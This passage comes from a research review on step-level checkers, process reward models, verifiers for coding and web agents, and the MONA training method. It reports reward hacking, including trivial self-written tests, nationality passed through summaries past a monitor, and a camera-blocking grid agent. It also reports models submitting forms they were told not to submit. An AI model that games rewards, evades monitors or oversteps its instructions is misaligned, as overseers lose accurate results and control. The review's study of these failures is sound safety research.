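| Untrained 4B model judges actions at every step | 76.4% (2.26) | 72.5% (2.03) |
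| Trained 4B model checks selected steps | 77.2% (1.09) | 74.3% (1.13) |
| Perfect choice among three finished runs | 82.2% (3.00) | 80.6% (3.00) |

Checking every step raised success by at most one point, much less than the compounding formula predicts. An unchecked MiniMax run takes 46 steps on average. If every failure came from one fatal step, a success rate of 75.5% would imply an error rate of 0.6% per step, and a checker with *d* = 80% and *f* = 5% would raise success to 94%. Either these judges are poor at spotting the steps that matter, or most failures do not come from isolated bad steps. The last row gives some support to the second explanation, since on 18% of the tasks, all three MiniMax runs failed.

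The gains from selective checking are small enough to doubt. The best result for MiniMax is 1.7 points above the baseline, or about nine tasks, and the reported spread is 1.4 points for the baseline and 0.9 for the checked runs. Zou and colleagues also chose MiniMax's thresholds using 202 of the same 500 tasks. One variant of their checker intervened on only 0.45% of steps, or roughly 100 times in 500 tasks, and still scored 1.5 points above the baseline. The similar gain with DeepSeek is somewhat better evidence, because Zou and colleagues trained the checker without DeepSeek's actions and did not tune the threshold separately for each variant.

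Checking every step is expensive because the policy has to write several proposals and the judge has to reread a growing history each time. When MiniMax served as its own judge, runs became 17% shorter, but total cost more than tripled. Zou and colleagues estimate that under typical prices, runs would have to become 66% shorter to offset the cost of checking. Their cost figures for the 4-billion-parameter checker exclude the checker's own computation.

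A stronger verifier can do much more. *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that type commands into a terminal. At each step the policy, TMAX-9B, proposed eight actions, and a verifier chose one before anything ran. The verifier saw the task, the history and the proposed actions, but not the policy's reasoning for them.

| How the system chose | Tasks solved | Environment runs |
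|---|---|---|
| First proposal, no checking | 50.0% | 1 |
| TMAX-9B picks from a list of eight actions | 51.0% | 1 |
| TMAX-9B compares the actions in pairs | 54.8% | 1 |
| TMAX-9B, trained as a judge, compares pairs | 57.1% | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol picks from the list | 68.0% | 1 |
| TMAX-9B picks one of three finished runs | 55.1% | 3 |
| TMAX-9B picks one of seven finished runs | 59.2% | 7 |
| Trained pair comparison, then one of three runs | 66.3% | 3 |

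The policy was the same in every row, so it must often have proposed better actions than the ones it would have taken on its own. But GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than TMAX-9B, and it steers the whole run by choosing every action. A developer who can afford to call GPT-5.6 Sol at every step could also let it do the task itself. Training TMAX-9B on 117,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons closed only part of the gap.

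Comparing all pairs of eight actions takes 28 judgments per step. The untrained judge wrote about 126,000 tokens per run when comparing pairs, compared with 600 when it picked from a list. Asking for a preference without written reasoning cut total token use by more than a fifth and slightly improved TMAX-9B's results, but it lowered success for the 4- and 27-billion-parameter versions.

Kang and colleagues also had another model review the trained judge's disagreements with GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the trained judge's clear failures, 67% concerned what a command would do or whether it could run in the current environment. The two judges also agreed less often later in a run, choosing the same action in 68% of cases during the first four turns and 54% between turns 17 and 32. This drop suggests that the detection rate may fall as the history grows, whereas the compounding formula treats it as constant.

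Other results are harder to compare. *SWE-RM* (Shum et al., 2025) trained a model to choose among finished coding runs without executing tests, which raised Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6% on SWE-bench Verified. MiniMax gained much less by choosing among its own runs, which suggests that training a model specifically for selection can be worthwhile. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu et al., 2025) monitored agents during their runs and intervened when something looked wrong. Success on problematic cases rose by between 6.9% and 23.5% with almost no overhead, but the gain over a whole benchmark would be smaller. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) uses the same step scorer to train its policy and to guide it afterwards, so its checking is not limited to deployment.

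Few of these policies were trained on outcomes alone either. MiniMax adds process rewards when it trains its M2 models, and DeepSeek's V4 models learn partly by imitating specialists. TMAX-9B comes closest, since its developers trained it by reinforcement learning on synthetic terminal tasks. It gained about five points from judging its own actions.

### Web and computer-use agents

For *Web-Shepherd*, Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM for agents that use websites. The PRM turns the user's request into a checklist of subgoals, then estimates how far each proposed action advances each subgoal. The training data contains about 40,000 pairs of better and worse actions. With GPT-4o-mini as the policy, a search guided by this PRM completed 34.55% of tasks on WebArena-lite, a benchmark of simulated websites. This was 10.9 points higher than when GPT-4o-mini also scored the actions,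 at a tenth of the cost. An earlier kind of search, with GPT-4o as the judge, cost about $14,000 for 812 tasks, or $17 each.

Kim and colleagues also tested the scoring on its own. A judge saw five possible actions at each step and passed a task only if it ranked the right one first every time. Their 8-billion-parameter PRM passed on 85% of the WebArena tasks, and GPT-4o on at most 15%. The gap between 85% and 34.55% is unsurprising, because the test always includes a right action among the five, while a weak policy may never propose one. GPT-4o-mini is an older general model, so the result is little evidence about outcome-trained reasoning models.

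A web checker does not have access to everything that determines an action's effect. *WebOperator* (2025), which scores actions in a similar way without executing them, notes that an agent cannot access a site's database entries, for example. For agents that operate a whole computer or phone, *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) mentions a step scorer called GUI-Shepherd that added 7.7 points on a set of Android tasks. But the paper discusses GUI-Shepherd as a source of rewards, so the gain may come from training.

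### Choosing a finished run or checking an action first

In mathematics, a system can write eight solutions and discard seven. An agent can do the same only if each run has its own copy of the environment, such as a separate copy of a code repository. Kim and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries eight times to book a plane ticket. If the tickets are non-refundable, choosing the best attempt afterwards still leaves the user with the other tickets.

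Copies are not always easy to make, even for software. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), which describes a verifier for computer-use agents, says that restoring a finished run from a virtual machine snapshot is slow and takes a lot of storage, and that repeating the run's actions may produce a different result. The paper therefore limits the verifier to reading files and pages, so that several checks can share the environment without disturbing it. This reduces the time and storage needed to judge a finished run, but it does not undo anything the run did.

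Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended behaviour by its Claude models, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. In a case from October 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed during an evaluation to stop before the final submission. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases it has found as minimal.

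Choosing among finished runs would have made such an error more likely to do harm. If each run has a 10% chance of submitting the form, eight runs on the live site have a 57% chance of submitting it at least once. A checker could then choose a run that followed the instructions after another run had already submitted the form. Using copies of the website for the runs would prevent this, as long as the agent stays inside them. In another case in the same report, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

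A check before the click could have stopped the submission, but only if the checker had correctly predicted what the click would do. Haiku was wrong about the next page, and a checker that read the same page could easily have made the same mistake and approved the click. Kang and colleagues found that this kind of failure was the most common one in their trained judge.

When the checker rejects an action that cannot be undone, it is safer to stop and ask a person than to let the policy try again. If a step is easy to undo, the policy can keep proposing new versions until one passes. But if it keeps proposing the same harmful action and the checker has an independent 20% chance of missing it each time, the action has a 67% chance of getting through within five tries. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that stops and alerts a person in its test environments.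 When a classifier detects that a model is trying to escape the environment, or has unexpectedly gained internet access, the system blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and sends the alert.

But if the system stops at every alarm, false alarms will repeatedly interrupt long tasks. With the rates from the first example, a 200-step task would produce 11.5 alarms on average, about 10 of them false. If only five of the 200 steps are irreversible and the system asks a person only about alarms on those steps, the average falls to 0.3 alarms per task. Kang and colleagues tested whether agents complete tasks, not whether their commands are safe, so they recommend restricted permissions, isolated environments and human approval for irreversible actions in addition to a checker.

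### Where to put the checks

Emadi gives a mathematical answer to the question of where to check a long process, though for a slightly different purpose. Suppose a developer has records of many runs and wants to know whether a certain step tends to cause failures. Each later step blurs the connection between that step and the result. If a fraction η of the statistical signal survives each step, the number of runs needed grows like (1/η)^*distance*, where the distance is the number of steps to the next check or to the final result. With *n* runs and an initial signal of strength Δ², the developer can trace a result back about

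log(*n*Δ²) / log(1/η) steps

With a million runs, Δ² = 0.1 and η = 0.9, that is about 110 steps, so a 200-step task would need at least one check along the way. Emadi proves that if the signal fades equally at every step, evenly spaced checks are best, because they make the longest unchecked stretch as short as possible. If the signal fades faster in some places, those places need more checks.

This helps a developer find out which steps cause failures. For stopping an error during a run, the spacing depends on how much work the system has to repeat. Suppose the system checks after every *g* steps, the checker is perfect, and a detected error sends the agent back to the last check. A task of *H* steps then takes *H* / (1 − *e*)^*g* steps on average. For 200 steps and an error rate of 1%:

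| Check after every | Steps carried out | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 202 | 202 |
| 10 steps | 221 | 22 |
| 50 steps | 331 | 7 |
| 200 steps | 1,493 | 7 |

Checking every ten steps needs about a ninth of the checks and only 9% more steps than checking every step. Checking only at the end saves almost no checks compared with checking every 50 steps, because most attempts fail and each attempt needs its own check.

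Some steps in an agent's run matter more than others. In a preliminary test with MiniMax, Zou and colleagues compared five proposals at a time in different parts of a run. Checking every fifth step lowered success by 0.5 points. Checking only the closing steps, about 4% of the total, raised it by 1.1 points, more than checking the exploration, repair or testing phases. Each figure comes from a single pass through the benchmark, so the order could be due to chance. Late checks still have an obvious advantage, because an agent can repair an early mistake in later steps but cannot repair one made in the last step.

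Checks can also disrupt the agent's work. When Zou and colleagues told the policy that a verifier would choose among its proposals, and asked it to make them diverse, success fell by 5 to 6 points. The agent's behaviour changed most when it moved from exploring the code to fixing it.

An irreversible action needs a check immediately before it, even if none is scheduled at that point. The check has to cover the earlier work as well as the action itself, because a click on "Pay" may be the right next step even though the agent entered the wrong amount twenty steps earlier. The system also has to identify which actions are irreversible, and Haiku's error shows that it should not rely on the agent's judgment for this. A fixed rule that holds every form submission on a live website for approval would have caught that error, but it would also hold many harmless searches.

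## Sound reasoning: selecting for it and training for it

The results so far mostly measure right answers and completed tasks. Early proponents of step-level training also argued that it would make reasoning sounder, meaning that fewer right answers would come from reasoning with a wrong step. A developer can use a checker for this during training or only at deployment.

To compare these uses fairly, a study has to measure trace error four times with the same checker:

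| | Checker does not choose the solution | Checker chooses the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on final answers | A | B |
| Policy trained on the checker's scores | C | D |

The fall from A to B is the effect of selection. The fall from B to D is the effect of adding training when the developer already runs the checker at deployment. Comparing B with C shows whether selection can replace training. None of the studies below covers all four cells, and most cover only one row or one column.

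### Grade-school problems in 2022

Uesato and colleagues came closest, using a 70-billion-parameter language model on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K. Each policy wrote 96 solutions per problem. One system chose the answer by majority vote and returned a random solution that reached it. The other chose the answer by score-weighted vote and returned the highest-scoring solution that reached it. To measure trace error, two people checked solutions with correct final answers for major mistakes, covering 200 problems for each system.

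One problem was to find how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. In a flawed solution, the policy correctly multiplied 3 by 2 and then 6 by 2 to get 12, but justified the second step by writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

Some policies began as the base model with five worked examples in its prompt (a "few-shot" start), which were the only human-written steps they used. Others were first trained to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K's training set, which has about 7,000 problems. Uesato and colleagues then trained the policies in rounds. For outcome training, they sampled 96 solutions per problem and fine-tuned the policy on those that reached the right answer. For training on ORM scores, they fine-tuned it on the solution that the ORM scored highest. For training on PRM scores, they built each solution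 one step at a time, keeping the best of 96 candidates for each step, and fine-tuned the policy on the result.

| Starting point | Further training | What chose the solution | Trace error (range) | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | Final answers | Voting | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) | 23.5% |
| Few-shot | Final answers | ORM | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) | 16.6% |
| Few-shot | ORM scores | ORM | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) | 13.8% |
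| Human solutions | Final answers | Voting | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) | 20.2% |
| Human solutions | Final answers | ORM | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) | 14.2% |
| Human solutions | ORM scores | ORM | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) | 12.7% |
| Human solutions | None | PRM | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) | 14.1% |
| Human solutions | PRM scores | PRM | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) | 12.9% |

A solution counts as flawed at the low end of each range only if both readers found a mistake, and at the high end if at least one did.

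For policies that started from human solutions, selection accounted for nearly all of the reduction in trace error. Using the ORM to select solutions cut trace error from 12.1% to 3.7%, and also training on the ORM's scores lowered it only to 3.4%. With PRM selection, trace error was about the same without reinforcement learning (3.5%) as after step-level training (3.8%).

For policies with a few-shot start, training seems to have mattered more, but all of its apparent advantage comes from solutions on which the readers disagreed. Selection with the ORM lowered trace error from 19.8% to 12.4%, and training on the ORM's scores lowered it further to 5.5%, the clearest case in the study of training adding something that selection could not. When only mistakes that both readers found are counted, trace error was 2.1% with selection alone and 2.6% with training as well.

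The readers gave the same verdict on 87% of solutions, but they would often have agreed by chance because most solutions were sound. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement. Uesato and colleagues suggest that mistakes are subtler in solutions that reach the right answer. They also published an example of a solution that they would have passed but a reader failed because of a blank line.

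The study also didn't test the pairing that matters most for deployment-only checking, which is a PRM choosing among solutions from a policy trained on final answers. The ORM is a reasonable stand-in for the PRM here because its scores agreed well with human step labels on these problems. The PRM also started as a copy of the ORM and was then trained on step labels for 1,560 solutions.

Cell C is empty too, because nobody measured trace error for a checker-trained policy without a checker at deployment. That matters to a developer who can run only one attempt per problem and so has nothing to select from. For policies that started from human solutions, the final answer from a single attempt was wrong 41.1% of the time before reinforcement learning, 35.0% after training on final answers, 34.4% after training on PRM scores and 31.2% after training on ORM scores. Training on a checker's scores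 therefore reduced final-answer errors in single attempts, though the PRM's advantage over training on final answers was only 0.6 percentage points.

### Where the policy starts

With the same outcome training and the same kind of ORM selecting solutions, starting from few-shot prompting led to 12.4% trace error, while starting from human solutions led to 3.7%. This difference was larger than the effect of adding step-level training in any comparison that began from human solutions.

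Outcome training keeps any reasoning that reaches the right answer, so a policy that starts with faulty reasoning can retain much of it through training. In their few-shot runs, Uesato and colleagues discarded each round's solutions before the next because the early ones contained many wrong steps that they did not want the policy to imitate. A policy that starts with better reasoning can also retain it. With voting, the policy that had learned from human solutions showed no clear change in trace error, which was 11.4% before outcome training and 12.1% after it.

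This result supports pure outcome training less than it first appears to, because people had supervised the 3.7% system's reasoning before reinforcement learning. They did this with written solutions instead of by scoring the policy's own steps. The solutions show the policy what every step should look like, and Uesato and colleagues count imitating them as process-based training.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* reports a similar effect in a newer model, Qwen2.5-3B. The experiment used eight puzzle and matrix tasks on which outcome training had left the reasoning nearly useless to a reader. A second model tried to answer from the reasoning alone, and then from the reasoning and the question together. Under outcome training, the share of cases in which the two answers matched fell from about 20% to below 10%. If the policy first imitated reasoning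 by OpenAI's o3-mini, the share rose during the same outcome training:

| Examples imitated first | Answers that matched at the end |
|---|---|
| None | under 10% |
| 2 or 8 | about 45–50% |
| 64 | about 65% |
| 512 | about 75% |

The examples contained reasoning but no final answers, so the policy was not simply learning the solutions. The test supports the point about starting positions, though it does not check whether every step is valid or whether the policy used those steps to reach its answer. It also suggests that a few dozen good examples may be enough to change what outcome training produces.

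### Declining to answer

A system can also use a checker to improve what users receive, by declining to answer when even the best solution has a low score. Uesato and colleagues tried this with the PRM and the policy that had learned from human solutions. When the system declined 30% of questions, the error rate on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. When it declined half, the error rate fell to 1.5%.

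Out of 1,000 questions, the original system would get 141 wrong. If it declines 300, it answers 700 and gets about 19 of them wrong. Of the 300 it declines, it would have got about 122 wrong and 178 right. Declining another 200 would prevent only about 11 more errors and lose 189 right answers. Whether declining is worthwhile depends on what happens to a declined question. A homework helper can send it to a teacher, while an exam-taking system gets no credit for it.

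This use needs only a reliable ranking, because the developer chooses what share of questions to decline and sets the threshold to match. The share declined could still drift from that target if users start asking harder questions than the ones the developer used to set the threshold.

Abstention worked less well for the few-shot policy trained on final answers. Declining 30% of questions cut its error rate by a factor of about three, compared with about five for the policy that had learned from human solutions. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a reward model can judge its confidence better when a right answer usually comes with right steps, but they did not test this. They also did not measure trace error among the remaining answers, so the lower rate of wrong answers is only indirect evidence of sound reasoning.

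### The limit on what selection can find

Selection seems to improve soundness less on harder problems. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read the solutions that several selection methods returned. On 90 AIME problems, a 72-billion-parameter ORM chose among up to 256 attempts. On 100 easier competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter PRM guided two kinds of tree search. More attempts generally raised the share of solutions that were both right and sound, but at every number of attempts, some solutions with right answers were unsound.

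Flawed solutions were more common on harder problems, and their frequency also depended heavily on the policy. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics produced proportionally fewer of them than a general 70-billion-parameter Llama model, mainly because the Llama model skipped more steps and made more logical errors. Wang, Yang and colleagues let their readers overlook minor errors that did not affect the answer, so some solutions like the bus example may have passed as sound. They did not train any policies or test models that reason at length, so their study covers only selection.

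*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that selection is limited by the solutions a model produces. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on final answers and sampled 1,024 solutions to each problem in AIME 2024. The model reached the right answer at least once on about 58% of the problems, but it produced a solution that was both right and sound on only 26.7%, which is the most that even a perfect checker could achieve by selecting among these samples.

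They then trained the same starting model with a different reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem, and a smaller reward model learned to mark solutions against these rubrics. Its mark replaced the reward for a correct final answer. After this training, the policy produced at least one solution with a correct answer and sound reasoning for 62.6% of the AIME problems in 1,024 attempts.

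This comparison shows that training on the reasoning changed the pool of solutions, and so raised the limit on what any checker could find. It does not show how close a real checker would get to the limit with or without that training, because Mang and colleagues did not use their rubric model to choose among the outcome-trained policy's solutions. The rubric reward is also not quite step-level training, because it gives each solution one mark for all of its reasoning.

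Gemini judged which solutions were sound, and it accepted about 3% of the solutions that human readers found flawed. If a policy reaches the right answer to a problem 50 times, always through flawed reasoning, there is a 78% chance that Gemini accepts at least one of these solutions, assuming its errors are independent. Both totals may therefore be too high. These errors probably did not favour the rubric-trained policy, because Gemini accepted 8 of 152 flawed solutions from the outcome-trained policy and only 1 of 153 from the rubric-trained policy.

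The same human readings give a much smaller estimate of the rubrics' effect. Across four problem sets, readers found flaws in 38% of the outcome-trained policy's right-answer solutions and 33% of the rubric-trained policy's. These rates are far above Uesato and colleagues' partly because the problems were harder. For both policies together, the rate was 14% on MATH500 and 53% on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad questions. The readers were also strict, and could fail a solution for dividing by *x* without checking that *x* was not zero.

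Trace error reflects the reasoning behind a typical correct answer, while the AIME figures depend on whether the policy ever writes a sound solution to a hard problem. Rubric training improved the AIME figures much more than trace error. It also helped the policy solve more problems, and if the additional ones were harder, they may have kept its trace error up.

### Which flaws training removed

A "miracle step", the flaw that gives the paper its name, is a jump from confused or invalid work to the right expression. One likely cause is that the model has memorized the answer. When Mang and colleagues prompted the policy for an answer without any working, the right one was among its 64 most likely responses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other flaws. Outcome training rewards a memorized answer as fully as a derived one. A checker that estimates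 step value would also tend to accept the jump, since a policy that has memorized the answer is likely to reach it whatever steps came before.

With rubric training, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and failures to check a condition such as *x* ≠ 0 fell from 232 to 113. But errors that did not affect the final answer, such as the false sum in the bus solution, rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute the rise to longer derivations, which leave more room for small slips. Their counts exclude flawed solutions that Gemini had given full marks under the rubric, so they omit some of the errors that rubrics miss.

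A developer could try to catch the same flaws at deployment, but existing checkers may not be good enough. Mang and colleagues compared three at spotting flawed solutions with right answers. The rubric model had an F1 score (the balance between catching flaws and avoiding false alarms) of 0.69. A general 4-billion-parameter model prompted with a list of the common flaws scored 0.55, and an existing PRM scored 0.38. Even a solution that the rubric model gave full marks had a 17.6% chance of flawed reasoning. The rubric model also needs a rubric for every new problem, which would mean calling a stronger model each time.

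Newer and larger models still made these mistakes, but less often. Mang and colleagues gave four leading models of 2025 a set of 32 problems that their own small policy had solved only through flawed reasoning. Human readers found flawed reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These are not typical error rates, because the set was deliberately difficult and o4-mini's very short explanations made its reasoning hard to judge.

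### Selecting the examples a policy learns from

A PRM can also influence training without supplying a reward. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes PROF, a method in which the policy writes eight attempts at each problem and is trained on four of them with outcome rewards. PROF favours correct attempts with high average step scores and tries to keep a balance of right and wrong attempts. Because the step scores help determine which attempts the policy learns from, PROF is not deployment-only checking.

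One of their measurements nevertheless shows the effect of selection alone. They sampled 2,000 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model before reinforcement learning, and Claude found flawed reasoning in 26% of those with right answers. Discarding the half of the right-answer solutions with the lowest PRM scores removed 66% of the flawed ones. Out of 1,000 right-answer solutions, about 263 would be flawed, and selection would leave 90 of these among the 500 it kept, while also discarding 327 sound solutions. Trace error thus fell from 26% to 18%.

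Claude found flaws in 8% of right-answer solutions from a policy trained only on outcomes and 6% of those from one trained with PROF. Outcome training apparently improved soundness much more than filtering the untrained model's solutions had, and the PRM then added a small improvement. The first comparison is rough because the solutions before and after training came from different samples of problems. It is still evidence against the idea that outcome training generally leaves bad reasoning in place, at least for a model that already has substantial mathematical training.

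The missing test would use the PRM to filter the outcome-trained policy's solutions at deployment. If the PRM worked as well on these solutions as on the untrained model's, discarding the lower-scoring half would reduce trace error from 8% to about 5.5%, slightly below PROF's 6%. But the outcome-trained policy's errors could easily be harder to catch, so this calculation shows only that the two-point gain from training is small enough for selection to match.

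Ye and colleagues also tested the more obvious approach of adding the PRM's average step score to the outcome reward. The policy learned to raise its average by writing long, repetitive solutions, which is reward hacking. Its accuracy across five sets of problems was 47.3%, compared with 49.9% for outcome training alone and 51.7% for the better version of PROF. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, adding the scores cut accuracy from 23.6% to 15.7%. PROF was less vulnerable to this, but when they raised the number of attempts it could choose from, its accuracy improved at first and then declined, much as it can with best-of-N.

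PROF did better on all five problem sets on the paper's other measure of reasoning quality, the success rate of rollouts, but this measures step value rather than validity. Claude's audit is better evidence about soundness, although a two-point difference from one automated judge is still weak evidence.

### When rewarding steps makes reasoning worse

Step-level training can also reduce soundness if the step reward is a poor measure of validity. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small Qwen model (0.5 billion parameters) on GSM8K under several rewards. For the process reward, a program compared the calculations in each solution with those in a reference solution and scored the share of steps that matched. Solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference received a penalty. The mixed rewards combined this score with a reward for the final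 answer.

| Reward | Right final answers | Solutions with valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 33.1% | 56% |
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1% | 60% |

The policy trained only on steps gave the most right answers but had the least valid reasoning. Palandye and colleagues' abstract reports higher step validity for this policy than for the outcome-trained one, but their own measurements contradict this. Its solutions also differed most from the reference length on average. A likely explanation is that the reward credited individual calculations without checking whether they fitted together. In an error analysis, GPT-4o often found contradictions within this policy's solutions.

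Reasoning was much better when the final answer had a weight of just 10%, possibly because a solution then had to reach an answer. But a mixture with 90% of the weight on the final answer reached 49.3% accuracy, less than the final-answer reward alone. Palandye and colleagues ran each condition once and measured valid reasoning on 45 problems, so the 22% and 40% represent about 10 and 18 solutions. These percentages are shares of all 45 solutions, including those with wrong answers, so they don't measure trace error.

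This experiment had no checker at deployment, so it compared only training rewards. Its results are a reason to be cautious about treating step-level training as a fixed standard that selection has to match.

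## What a filter cannot change about training incentives

A checker used only at deployment can reject a gamed result, but training has already rewarded the policy for the habits that produced it. Ought's argument about gaming was about that reward. The argument matters most for agents, because an agent's early actions can change how its later ones are evaluated.

### The tampering argument

Uesato and colleagues make the argument with a hypothetical assistant that talks to the same users many times. If developers train it to maximise total reported satisfaction, it may nudge users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, because better ratings in later conversations reward the earlier nudge. Suppose instead that users rate each action separately, and that each rating affects only the action it describes. The assistant could still change what users want, but an action that did so would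 get no credit for the higher ratings that followed, so training would give the assistant no incentive to do this.

Developers could instead keep the outcome measure and penalise any sequences of actions they catch corrupting it. Uesato and colleagues point out that this works only for tampering that someone can detect. It is hard to tell whether a system has shifted its users' preferences, and many innocuous decisions can add up to a large effect. Developers would probably fix the most noticeable problems and miss the subtler ones.

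Their experiments could not test any of this because a model solving grade-school word problems cannot influence how its later steps are marked.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned the argument into a training method called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) and tested it at Google DeepMind. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward through at least two steps that are each necessary but not sufficient.

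In a situation *s*ᵢ, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action *a*ᵢ that maximises

*r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + expected sum of all later rewards

Myopic optimisation drops the second term and maximises only *r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ). But a policy trained this way has little reason to do groundwork that pays off later, so MONA adds an approval term:

*r*ᴵ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + *r*ᴬ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The policy can still learn long plans, but only those whose individual steps look useful to the overseer.

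Suppose a coding agent has to make a failing test pass. A reviewer scores its first edit, and the agent later earns a reward if the test passes.

| First edit | Reviewer's approval | Average later reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Loosen the test | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Training on the total favours loosening the test over the fix, even though the total includes a step-level score. The total would favour the fix only if the reviewer scored the loosened test below 0.1, which would mean recognising the trick. Training on approval alone favours the fix, even though the reviewer sees almost nothing wrong with loosening the test.

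Farquhar and colleagues prove the general point with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it affects. A policy has an incentive to control a variable if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that variable, to a reward that training is maximising for that action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such a path leads to every later reward:

*a*ᵢ → *s*ᵢ → *s*ᵢ₊₁ → … → *s*ⱼ → *r*ⱼ

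Without MONA, the policy has an incentive to control all later situations and rewards. With MONA, only the current step's rewards count, so the only paths from an action to a reward are *a*ᵢ → *s*ᵢ → *r*ᵢᴵ and *a*ᵢ → *s*ᵢ → *r*ᵢᴬ. This removes the incentive to set up later rewards, but the policy still has an incentive to win approval for its current step, for instance by misleading the person who rates it.

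The theorem covers only incentives, so a policy might still game its evaluation because it had a tendency to do so before reinforcement learning, or because the first step of a gaming strategy happens to look good on its own.

### Three environments built to invite gaming

In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash read a programming problem, wrote ten tests, and then wrote the code. A second model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code was rewarded mainly for the share of Gemini's own tests that it passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same scores and differed only in whether the reward for the code also counted towards the tests.

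Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the measured reward, but the policy's code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. After about 500 training steps, the policy responded to a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then writing code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA policy sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA had lower measured rewards but did better on the separate tests. Both policies tried gaming the reward during training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced it.

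The second environment tested whether a policy would hide information from a monitor. The policy summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only that summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best possible average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

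The policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored above 0.4, and the monitor rarely flagged anything. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the policy's score fell sharply. Its decisions therefore depended on nationality, which the summaries must have conveyed in a form the monitor did not detect. The MONA policy scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

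In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and got much the same result. So the monitor's penalty did not cause the policy to hide the information. The researchers suspect that the policy already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes, where an agent should push only one into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera with one box can push in both and collect two rewards. With perfect approval, fully myopic training led to the intended behaviour, while training that looked further ahead led the agent to block the camera. With noisier approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well.

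Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera. The agent stopped blocking it in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the task. MONA can therefore remove gaming that a policy has already learned, at least in a grid this simple. A filter would have to keep catching the gaming for as long as the policy was in use.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the contrast between ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA using data that Farquhar and colleagues had released. The ordinary agent gamed the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never gamed it and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath did not repeat the full neural-network training, so the check confirms only what the released data show.

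These experiments show that the mechanism works where gaming is easy to find, but not how often ordinary training leads to gaming. In both language-model environments, the policy takes only two steps. Results from a fourth environment, an auction in which two agents could profit by colluding, were inconclusive because the agents tried several ways to collude under ordinary reinforcement learning but did not settle on any, so there was no lasting gaming for MONA to prevent.

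### Approval based on what happens next

An overseer can guess poorly about whether an action will help, and one alternative is to run the task forward and see. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications. A separate, frozen model made the decision from the policy's summary, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The policy could not coordinate with its own later behaviour because it did not make the decisions.

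The policy still returned to gaming, by learning to write summaries that conveyed nationality to the frozen model, whose decisions then depended on it. The optimisation remained myopic, but the approval now included the outcome.

Math-Shepherd's rollout labels have the same flaw. They estimate a step's value, so they would reward an agent for any tampering that raised its measured result. The advantage functions that Jia and colleagues studied would do the same. Farquhar and colleagues cite Math-Shepherd among the methods that MONA rules out.

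Farquhar and colleagues list ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. The overseer judges whether the action would help them finish the task themselves.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues.
3. A more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market, makes that forecast.
4. The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and scores the result.
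5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
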